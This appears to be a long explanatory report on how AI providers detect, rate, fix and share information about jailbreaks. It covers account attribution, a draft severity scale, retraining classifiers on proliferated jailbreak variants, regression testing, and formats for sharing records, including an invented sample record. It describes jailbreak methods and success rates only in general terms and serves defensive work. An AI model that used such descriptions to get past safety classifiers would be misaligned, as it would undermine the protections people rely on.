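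Honest researchers can look like attackers because, to test safeguards, they may send known templates with dangerous payloads hundreds of times, perhaps from several accounts. A provider can check whether someone belongs to a bounty programme, but many independent researchers don't. Taking part doesn't prove good intentions either. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

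A wrong attribution can lead defenders to prepare for the wrong threat, and Unit 42 warns that naming a destructive group may provoke retaliation. The consequences for an individual can be worse, especially if the provider has already passed the name to a government. In GTG-10007, a hacking operation in China, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. It withheld their names but published their field of study, the province of their university and details of one student's internship and job search. People who know the students might recognise them from these details, and a misidentified student would have little chance to correct the record.

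Linking accounts also exposes lawful activity to investigators. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small Russian team developing software for attack drones, and investigators had to look at eight of them to establish that they had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Providers can limit the intrusion by restricting who may trace results to individuals, as Anthropic does when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and by checking account records before anyone reads conversations.

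### When a provider needs no attribution

Collier and Ronis recommend "just enough" attribution, in which analysts ask what they could do with a more specific answer and stop when it wouldn't change what they do.

| Decision | What the provider needs to establish |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to stop a jailbreak | That the jailbreak works |
| Close an account | That its user broke the rules |
| Keep a banned user from returning | That the same operator runs the new account |
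| Warn likely victims | The attacker's targets and methods |
| Sue someone or report them to the police | The person's identity |

*Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's description of its investigations team, limits attribution to cases "where the evidence allows". Anthropic banned the GTG-17001 account for weapons work even though the company could not identify the specific organisation behind it. Its study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity included only those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly. Anthropic had banned others on less information.

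To recognise a returning user, a provider must link their accounts but doesn't need to know their name. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic built detectors for the operation's patterns of activity because it expected whoever was behind it to open new accounts. Such a detector may also catch someone else running the same program, but the provider can stop the fake news without determining whether the two users are the same person.

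A provider can usually close an account without asking who is behind it, but stolen keys are an exception. If a company's key suddenly starts sending jailbreaks, the provider should find out whether the company still controls it. If the key was stolen, cancelling it and alerting the company stops the thief without punishing the victim, as a ban would.

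## Rating a jailbreak's severity and updating the safeguards

A provider can close an account as soon as it knows that the user broke the rules. Fixing the jailbreak they used takes more work and usually blocks some harmless requests too, so providers have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. They are unlikely ever to fix them all. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

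### The Fable 5 dispute

In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards against hacking. By 12 June, the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which had led the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the order also covered Anthropic staff who were not US citizens. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

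*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government cited national security. Resilient Cyber summarises the concern as the wrong people gaining offensive hacking ability. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In the first few days, it was probably hard to tell whether the jailbreak unlocked only routine work or the rest of that ability too.

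Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same things. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. This is good evidence that the jailbreak was minor, but such a comparison is fair only if the weaker models get the same starting point and the same number of attempts. Finding a vulnerability is much easier when the tester has pointed the model towards the faulty code.

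On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in writing that there had been "significant progress" and said the company had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

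By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its announcement.

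The new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, and security professionals were already complaining that Fable 5's safeguards got in the way of defensive work. Resilient Cyber's writer was using the model to look for research on jailbreaks when a classifier moved the conversation to Opus 4.8. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, focused more on the government's response. It called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

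Anthropic argued that the dispute arose partly because the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Developers didn't know which findings to work on first, and governments didn't know when to step in.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a first draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

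Along with the scale, Anthropic explained what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits, are part of the daily work of professional security testers. The classifiers should block these too until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
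- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning public systems. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, should get through, and any that don't are false alarms.

Looking for vulnerabilities can fall into either of the dual-use categories. It is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find the vulnerability, and low-risk if they can. The same comparison with other models is central to the CJS scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

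| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert hackers |
| Breadth | On how many targets and tasks does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
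| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The capability gain axis concerns skill at hacking, while the ease of weaponisation axis concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could therefore produce work that helps expert hackers and still be very difficult to use. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists twenty suspected vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick out those two, so the score should be lower.

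The analyst scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and anyone can use it. Otherwise the analyst adds up the four scores, and the total gives an initial level. Anthropic can raise this level if the total seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. It might raise the level, for example, if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one.

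*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic also applies the scale to a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in the logging software Log4j. The flaw let attackers run their own programs on other people's computers. *Log4shell*, a study of the flaw, notes that the flaw scored 10, the highest possible, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws.

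For December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it. The scoring would go as follows:

| Step | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else can find the flaw | 0, so the scoring stops |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, more if it also finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on the skill and number of attempts needed | Not scored |
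| Discoverability | Depends on who knows the technique | Not scored |
| Level | Set by the total, with the option to raise it | CJS-0 |

A difficult, confidential jailbreak that uncovered only Log4Shell would score little or nothing on three of the four axes, even though Log4Shell was one of the most serious software flaws of recent years. The option to raise the level matters in such a case. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers it, with the example of a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.

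The jailbroken model does the same thing on both dates, and Log4Shell is as dangerous to an unpatched computer as it ever was. CVSS rates the flaw itself, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. A record of only "CJS-0" would lose this distinction, so the provider should also store the date, the tools it used for comparison and the score on each axis.

### Two other scales

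The bounty programme 0DIN scores each jailbreak from 0 to 10 using its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score depends partly on "blast radius", the number of models and companies a jailbreak affects, and partly on "retargetability", how easily someone can adapt the jailbreak to other purposes. The score also depends on the answers the jailbreak gets from a model. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven automated measures that rate an answer from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains. The measures cover subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright.

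JEF and CJS can give opposite results. If the same prompt gets drug recipes from ten models, its JEF score rises because so many companies need to fix something. An analyst scoring capability gain would ask whether the recipes were already easy to find, and might score the prompt zero if they were. JEF is more useful to a bounty programme deciding which companies to tell, and it is easier to automate because software can check an answer against a list of expected details. Capability gain is closer to what a government wants to know, but it takes more judgement to estimate.

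The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. With the Forum involved, the industry may end up with one scale instead of a different one for each company.

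### Companies that grade themselves

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would presumably score zero for capability gain, since Anthropic reported that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. The jailbreak would then be rated CJS-0 on a scale drafted by Anthropic, even though it led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Amazon is helping to draft the scale, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic.

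That gives outsiders reason to want a second opinion, though it doesn't make the rating wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, the research group Gleave leads, but dispute the severity of the findings, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't promise to act. The rule that a company can't lower the initial level gives only limited protection, because the company also chooses the four scores that determine that level.

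Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body to take over the scale. It suggests the security group OWASP, which is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The commentary's writer is a founding member of the AIVSS project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and several US government agencies. The Frontier Model Forum is less independent than OWASP because it represents the companies whose products the scale would rate.

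A provider could answer much of the criticism without giving up control of its ratings. It could publish the score on each axis, the models it used for comparison and the number of attempts each model had. It could also ask the person who reported the jailbreak to score it before either side sees the other's scores. If the provider consistently scored capability gain lower than reporters did, everyone could see that they disagreed on that axis.

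### A baseline that moves

Anthropic justifies the comparison with existing tools by arguing that defenders use the same abilities as attackers. If every scanner can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it does little to stop an attacker but makes the flaw harder for the software's owner to fix.

Ratings therefore go out of date. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, a jailbreak that gives an attacker something unique in January may add nothing by September, even if the provider hasn't addressed it. A fall in a provider's average CJS level over that period could reflect progress in other companies' models rather than in its own safeguards.

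A more serious difficulty is deciding whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. This is a practical problem because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports low prices for jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose two companies' models can both write a dangerous exploit and are both easy to jailbreak. Each company could cite the other's model to give its own jailbreak a zero for capability gain, even though neither model would provide the exploit if both companies fixed their safeguards.

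A stricter baseline would exclude anything an attacker could get only by jailbreaking another company's model. It would still have to include open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings, is open-weight, so the Amazon jailbreak would probably get the same rating under this baseline.

### Adding up the scores

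Adding scores for things as different as breadth and discoverability makes sense if each point on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same amount. If each point triples it, for instance, a total of 6 means 3⁶ = 729 times the expected harm of a total of 0. This would fit Anthropic's description of the scale as logarithmic in spirit.

The trouble is that a point may be worth more on one axis than on another. Consider two hypothetical jailbreaks:

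| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret technique that helps experts | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Widely known trick that helps slightly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Both would start at the same CJS level. But suppose each point of capability gain multiplies harm by ten, and each point on the other axes multiplies it by three. The secret technique would then have a harm factor of 10⁴ × 3² = 90,000, and the well-known trick would have one of 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430. The secret technique would be about 37 times as harmful, despite having the same total. An analyst could raise its level by hand, but would first have to notice that the total was misleading.

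The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a different approach, in which the system's designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared examples from the groups, and the designers used their answers to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts then decided where to place the boundaries between levels such as "high" and "critical". Doing this for jailbreaks would take much less work, because four axes with five scores each would have only 625 combinations, and experts would need to compare only a sample of them. The result would still depend on the experts' opinions, but they would judge whole jailbreaks without having to assume that all points are equal.

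### Severity and priority

The history of CVSS also shows how organisations can misuse a good severity score. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing software flaws. But most organisations used scores that described how bad a flaw could be in theory and didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting it or whether the affected computer was connected to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC, a decision framework that accounts for these circumstances.

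Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 pieces of information about the flaw and attacks seen elsewhere. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based strategy.

Software companies often can't see attacks on their customers' computers, but an AI provider can search its recent traffic for a jailbreak and count the accounts using it. If two jailbreaks are both rated CJS-2 and one appears in 300 accounts, the provider should normally fix that one first. Finding no uses of a jailbreak is weaker evidence, because the search may miss rewritten versions and the provider may already have deleted the relevant conversations.

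The consequences also depend on where a customer uses the model. The same jailbreak may produce an embarrassing answer from a customer-service chatbot but shut down a company's servers when used on an agent with access to them. The provider often doesn't know which systems its customers have connected to the model, so its rating can't replace the customer's own assessment. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip that assessment, as most did with CVSS.

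### From a report to a fix

Whatever the rating, the provider first has to reproduce the jailbreak on the current model and safeguards, trying it several times. The analyst also has to check that the answers are correct and detailed, since a model may comply with a request and still give useless information.

A 2025 report by Anthropic on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons shows how much this check can matter. In a public contest, participants tried to get past the company's classifiers to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Graders awarded points for specific details, such as a temperature or a purification method. On seven of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than a version of the model with no safeguards (6.0 versus 9.6 on one question). Participants usually moved on once they had enough points to pass, so they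 might have got better answers by continuing.

The contest also showed that a universal jailbreak may not work immediately on every request. Only four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question answered all eight. After answering seven, each of the four needed at least three more hours to answer the last one. An analyst who tested such a jailbreak on two or three requests could easily misjudge its breadth and ease of weaponisation.

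Once the analyst has confirmed the jailbreak, the provider needs training examples. One prompt is not enough, because a classifier may learn its exact wording and miss the next version. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model write many variations of each observed jailbreak, a method they called jailbreak proliferation. They compared five defences that used these variations, including text-pattern filters and extra instructions to the model. The best defence retrained a classifier that reads prompts.

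With just one example of each jailbreak strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240. On a second set of attacks, which differed more from the examples, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 15. The results depended heavily on the quality of the model that wrote the variations and on the number of variations.

Anthropic later tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from human attackers. It divided them by date, generated variations of the earlier half, trained a classifier on these and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Dividing the prompts by date makes this a better test than a random split, because a real classifier also has to learn from past attacks and stop future ones. But the later attackers had been trying to beat the old classifier, and people who could experiment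 with the new one would probably have found more ways past it.

This method starts from a confirmed jailbreak, unlike routine self-training, so the provider can respond to a jailbreak that has appeared only once.

More examples may not help if a jailbreak exploits a basic weakness, such as a classifier that can't read an encoding. Anthropic's plan allows weeks or months to develop new defences in such cases, compared with one to ten days to adjust a classifier.

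### How many harmless requests to give up

Before using a new classifier, a provider has to test it on harmless prompts, especially ones that resemble the jailbreak or concern the same subject. When Anthropic trained a classifier on proliferated jailbreaks, it blocked 21.5% of the harmless biology questions in one difficult set, up from 17.9%. Few users ask graduate-level biology questions, so the effect on ordinary traffic would be much smaller, and an average over all users would greatly understate the problem for biologists. Anthropic expected that adding more harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would reduce these errors.

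Severity ratings can help decide how many false alarms are acceptable. If a service handles 10 million requests a day, a fix that wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them stops 10,000 harmless requests daily. That might be reasonable for a CJS-4 jailbreak but is hard to justify for a CJS-0. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the new classifier for Fable 5 was hard to justify by this standard. It made more sense as a way to get the export controls lifted.

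Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary safeguards against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. In such an emergency, a provider could block a whole subject for a few days while it trained a more precise classifier.

### Regression tests

A fix can stop working when the provider changes the model or its classifiers. Software developers guard against this with regression tests, which they rerun after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. A provider can do the same by saving each confirmed jailbreak, along with variations and similar harmless prompts, and running them all before each update.

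*Security Stress Test* (2026), a FAR.AI report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes how a public jailbreak written for the previous version worked unchanged on the new one. Attackers with little skill could get past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testing the new model against that jailbreak before release would have revealed the problem.

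Anthropic has used old attacks to compare classifiers. It collected prompts from an earlier bounty programme and kept those that had drawn at least half of the details an unprotected model would give. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new ones 98.3%. A separate test applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 prompts. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

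Scores this high can be misleading, because a classifier may have learned from the same attacks that appear in the test, or very similar ones. The provider should reserve some variations for testing only. It should also report results for each family separately, because a detector adjusted to catch one family can get worse at catching others, as Tehabsim and colleagues found.

### Time to detect and time to mitigate

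Two measurements describe how quickly a provider responds. Time to detect runs from the first successful use of a jailbreak until the provider learns of it, and time to mitigate runs from that point until a working fix is in place. If an attacker first uses a jailbreak on 1 March, the provider discovers it on 15 March and the fix goes live on 20 March, the time to detect is 14 days and the time to mitigate is 5 days.

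Retraining takes up very little of this time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deploying it sometimes took days. Detection can take far longer. A provider that monitored only public websites would have found the "Anarchy" jailbreaks of 2023 months late, so fixing them in one day instead of ten would have made little difference.

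Anthropic pays outside companies to look for new universal jailbreaks and for black markets that sell them. It also runs a second set of classifiers on finished conversations. These can be more accurate than the classifiers that block answers immediately, because they have more time and computing power.

Together, the two times determine how often attackers have a working jailbreak. If a new one appears every *T* days on average and each lasts *d* days before the provider fixes it, then, as long as they don't overlap:

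share of days with a working jailbreak = *d* / *T*

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each jailbreak lasted ten days, the prediction would hold only if new ones appeared at most once every 50 to 100 days. If Anthropic fixed each in one day, it would hold even with a new one every five to ten days.

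Anthropic considered this acceptable because it assumed that someone developing such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that worked for a few days would not give them enough help. This reasoning is much weaker for hacking, where an attacker may need only one exploit and can keep using it after the provider has fixed the jailbreak.

Average detection times leave out jailbreaks that the provider hasn't found, so the average can rise when detection improves. Suppose a provider detects ten jailbreaks after two days each, then improves its searches and finds two more that had each been circulating for 100 days. Its average detection time rises from two days to about 18.

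## What a shared record of a jailbreak would contain

A provider that has confirmed and fixed a jailbreak has information other providers could use, such as which models the jailbreak affects and what stopped it. To share this, the provider needs a record that other companies can check and load into their own systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms for reporting flaws in AI systems. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, classified flaws and harms in incompatible ways and followed no common machine-readable standard. Most identified the model only by name. Developers also wanted to know the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website, an API or another company's product) and where the user was, because laws differ between countries.

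### The fields

| Field | Why another provider needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifier and aliases | To tell whether two records describe the same jailbreak |
| Technique tags | To find related jailbreaks and choose a type of defence |
| Models and versions tested | To judge whether its own models may be vulnerable |
| Successes and attempts | To compare the result with its own tests |
| Harm area | To choose test requests and the right specialists |
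| Severity | To decide how soon to act |
| First and last sighting | To know how far back to search its logs, and whether anyone still uses the jailbreak |
| Source and confidence | To decide how far to trust the record |
| Known mitigations | To avoid repeating work that failed or blocked too many harmless requests |
| Handling restrictions | To know who may see the record and what they may do with it |

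Publicly known software flaws get a CVE number that every security company uses, but jailbreaks have no equivalent. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* entry in ATLAS has an identifier, AML.T0054, but it covers every jailbreak and even attacks that alter a model's weights. A record therefore needs its own number, technique tags from a more detailed taxonomy, and that taxonomy's name and version. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who has a similar complaint about AI agents. He says there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish when an agent uses access it shouldn't have.

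The date of the first sighting can mislead if the sender keeps logs for only 30 days, so the record should state how far back the sender searched. It should also name the source, because if two providers learned of a jailbreak from the same forum post and neither mentions the post, a third provider will think it has two independent reports. Finally, the record should state whether the jailbreak is public. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for setting priorities, but only two of the 12 forms included a question about it.

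### Making success rates comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 tries at each harmful request, while GCG had one. With that many tries, even a very unreliable attack will usually succeed at least once, so the two percentages measured different things.

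Even if the record gives the number of attempts, another lab can't always convert between the success rate for single attempts and the rate for repeated attempts. Suppose two jailbreaks each succeed on 20% of single attempts, but the first has a 20% chance on every attempt at any request, while the second always works on one request in five and never on the rest. After ten attempts at each request, the first will have worked at least once on about 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of requests, and the second still on only 20%. The record should therefore give successes and attempts for each request, as well as the totals.

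A shared record also needs a baseline, meaning the result of sending the same requests equally often without the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers very random. The model answered 83% of them at least once. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 tries, most of the jailbreaks tested on Llama 2 scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they show that a jailbreak's score means little without a baseline. Some jailbreaks hinder the attacker. In 20.3% of Hong and colleagues' comparisons on open-weight models, the model answered the plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer to the jailbroken version.

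The choice of judge can also create apparent differences between models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of the prompts. The judge correctly flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. For the second model, those figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A record should name the judge and say how often people agreed with it on the tested model's answers.

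Finally, the record should list the model version and test date with each success rate, because successive models can respond very differently to the same prompts. A provider can also change a hosted model or its classifiers without changing the model's name, so Hong and colleagues treat every result on a hosted model as a measurement at a particular time.

### Existing formats

STIX, a standard format for threat intelligence, describes things such as actors, malware and indicators as separate, linked objects. It already has places for a record's identifier, author, confidence and mitigations, and for the first and last sighting. TAXII is a protocol for sending STIX data from one organisation's server to another's. It could carry jailbreak records without changes, because it works the same way whatever the STIX objects describe.

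STIX has no object for a prompt. *When Prompts Become Indicators*, a post from the threat intelligence company dogesec, proposes adding one that holds only the text. A separate indicator holds the analyst's interpretation and confidence, which can change while the text stays the same. The proposal has no fields for attempts, the judge or the baseline, and recipients can use the new object only if their software supports the extension.

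Converting records between formats can also distort them. In a second post, dogesec converts entries from PromptIntel, a catalogue of hostile prompts, into STIX. Nobody had rated the example entry, so its average rating was 0. The conversion copies that number into the STIX confidence field, which makes an unrated prompt look like one the sender has no confidence in. The prompt's severity is also listed as medium in the entry but high in the detection rule stored inside it. The model is identified in the entry only as "GPT-4".

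MISP is a free platform that groups of organisations use to share threat data, and it already has an object for AI prompts. As of April 2025, this object had six fields: the prompt, the model, the speaker's role in the conversation, a persona for the model, a result and a comment. The possible results included "Dangerous" and "Harmless", but an analyst had to record the number of attempts as a comment. Adding an object specifically for jailbreaks should be fairly easy, because MISP lets anyone propose one and usually accepts it if it fits an existing use.

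The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that set how far recipients may pass information on. TLP:RED is for the named recipients only. TLP:AMBER allows sharing on a need-to-know basis within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community, and TLP:CLEAR has no limit. STIX and MISP can both attach these labels to a record.

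TLP limits who may see a jailbreak but not what they may do with it. A provider might want a competitor to test its own safeguards with a shared prompt, but not to train an attacking model on that prompt. TLP also doesn't specify whether a classifier trained on a RED prompt is itself RED. The handling field should therefore list the permitted uses, set a deletion date and say whether recipients may distribute detectors they build from the record.

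### Pattern rules for prompts

Malware analysts can share a way of recognising a program without sending the program itself. They often do this with YARA rules, which list sequences of bytes and the conditions for a match. A rule can allow for small changes to the program, for instance by accepting any four to six bytes at a given point in a sequence.

NOVA, a beta tool by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, applies the same idea to prompts. A rule can combine three kinds of test: keywords or text patterns, similarity in meaning to a reference sentence, and a question that a language model answers about the prompt. The Nova Hunting project keeps a public collection of these rules.

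A rule that looks only for exact text fails once an attacker rewords the prompt. dogesec argues that NOVA rules still work after rewording because of the other two tests, but this depends on how a rule combines the three. One of dogesec's examples requires a keyword as well as a match on one of the other tests, so a prompt that used a synonym would evade it. Without the keyword requirement, the rule would be harder to evade, but the slower tests would have to run on every prompt and would probably flag more harmless ones. The similarity test's results also depend on the embedding model, so the record has to name the model along with the threshold.

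The same example describes a payload, a request for code that runs commands sent over a network. It could flag a student's networking exercise, and it would miss a prompt that used the same template to ask about poisons. A rule for a jailbreak family has to describe the template instead.

### How much of the jailbreak to reveal

The more detail a record contains, the more it helps both defenders and anyone who steals it. A critique on the AI Incident Database website complains that a company's report on misuse left out technical indicators and, more importantly, the attackers' prompts. Analysts could have used those prompts to search their own logs, but publishing them would also have given them to other attackers. A provider can choose among several levels of detail:

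| What the provider shares | What a recipient can do | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the technique | Look for examples and write its own tests | Try to recreate the jailbreak |
| Synthetic variants | Train a classifier | Use any variants that work |
| Trained detector without its samples | Block similar prompts immediately | Try prompts on it in private until one passes |
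| Full prompt | Reproduce the jailbreak, measure it and test every later fix | Use it immediately |

A description is fairly safe to share if the technique is well known and hard to carry out, but if the technique is new and simple, one sentence may be enough for an attacker to use it.

Synthetic variants of a prompt can provide much of the original's defensive value. In earlier tests, a classifier trained on variations of a single example stopped most attacks of the same kind. But sharing a hundred working variants is at least as risky as sharing the original. The sender could weaken the variants so that they no longer work, though a classifier trained on them might then miss working attacks.

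A detector is quick to use, but the recipient can't see what the detector learned, so the recipient has to measure false alarms on its own traffic. The detector also has to read text, because one that reads activations would work only on the model it was built for.

A record sometimes needs the full prompt, because a provider can't confirm that its model is vulnerable without something to run. Even then, the sender can replace the payload with a placeholder and leave out the model's harmful answer. Some material shouldn't go into a record at all. Longpre and colleagues designed a reporting form with an early question about whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. Reporters who answer yes are referred to the proper authorities and can't submit the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

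How much detail to share depends on what an attacker would gain from it. If a prompt is already on a public forum, withholding it from other providers protects nobody. If it is secret and still works on several companies' models, the sender could circulate a description and give the full prompt only to providers that need to test it. Even after those models are fixed, the prompt isn't safe to publish if it also works on open-weight models.

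### Matching prompts without revealing them

Sometimes a provider only wants to know whether anyone else has seen a prompt. Two companies could compare hashes, but those match only if the text is identical. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) describe a fingerprint that stays similar when the wording changes. They designed it for Microsoft, where privacy rules prevent separate AI services from sharing users' prompts with each other.

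The system removes names, account numbers and other personal details, then converts the prompt into an embedding of, for example, 768 numbers. It replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0. Finally, it flips each bit at random with probability

1 / (*e*^α + 1)

where a smaller α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, it flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 out of 768. Two unrelated fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, so another service can still recognise a match by counting the differences.

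In a test on paraphrased attacks, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. When the researchers searched 100,000 mostly harmless prompts for a paraphrase of a known attack, BinaryShield ranked the right one first 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings. Privacy protection greatly reduces accuracy, however. At α = 1, the right match ranked first only 44% of the time, even in a collection half as large.

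The paraphrase test was fairly easy because the pairs that shouldn't match were unrelated harmless prompts. Telling apart two jailbreaks on the same subject would be harder, and the sender would have to remove the payload first. Gill and colleagues also didn't test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint.

Anyone who obtains a fingerprint can also guess which prompt it came from, then check by fingerprinting that prompt and comparing the two. This risk is hard to avoid because providers use the same comparison to find matches. An attacker with access to the shared fingerprints could learn whether providers already knew about a template the attacker had kept private, so the fingerprints need handling restrictions too.

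### A fictional record

The jailbreak, models and results in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and aliases | JB-2026-0147, revision 3; a second provider calls it "Lantern" |
| Technique tags | Role-play (main), encoding; taxonomy version 2.1 |
| Models and versions tested | Model A 4.1 and Model B 2.0, through the API with all safeguards on, 6 November 2026 |
| Successes and attempts | 40 requests, 10 attempts each. Model A: 72 of 400 attempts, at least one success on 18 requests. Model B: 3 of 400 attempts, on 3 requests. Results for each request attached |
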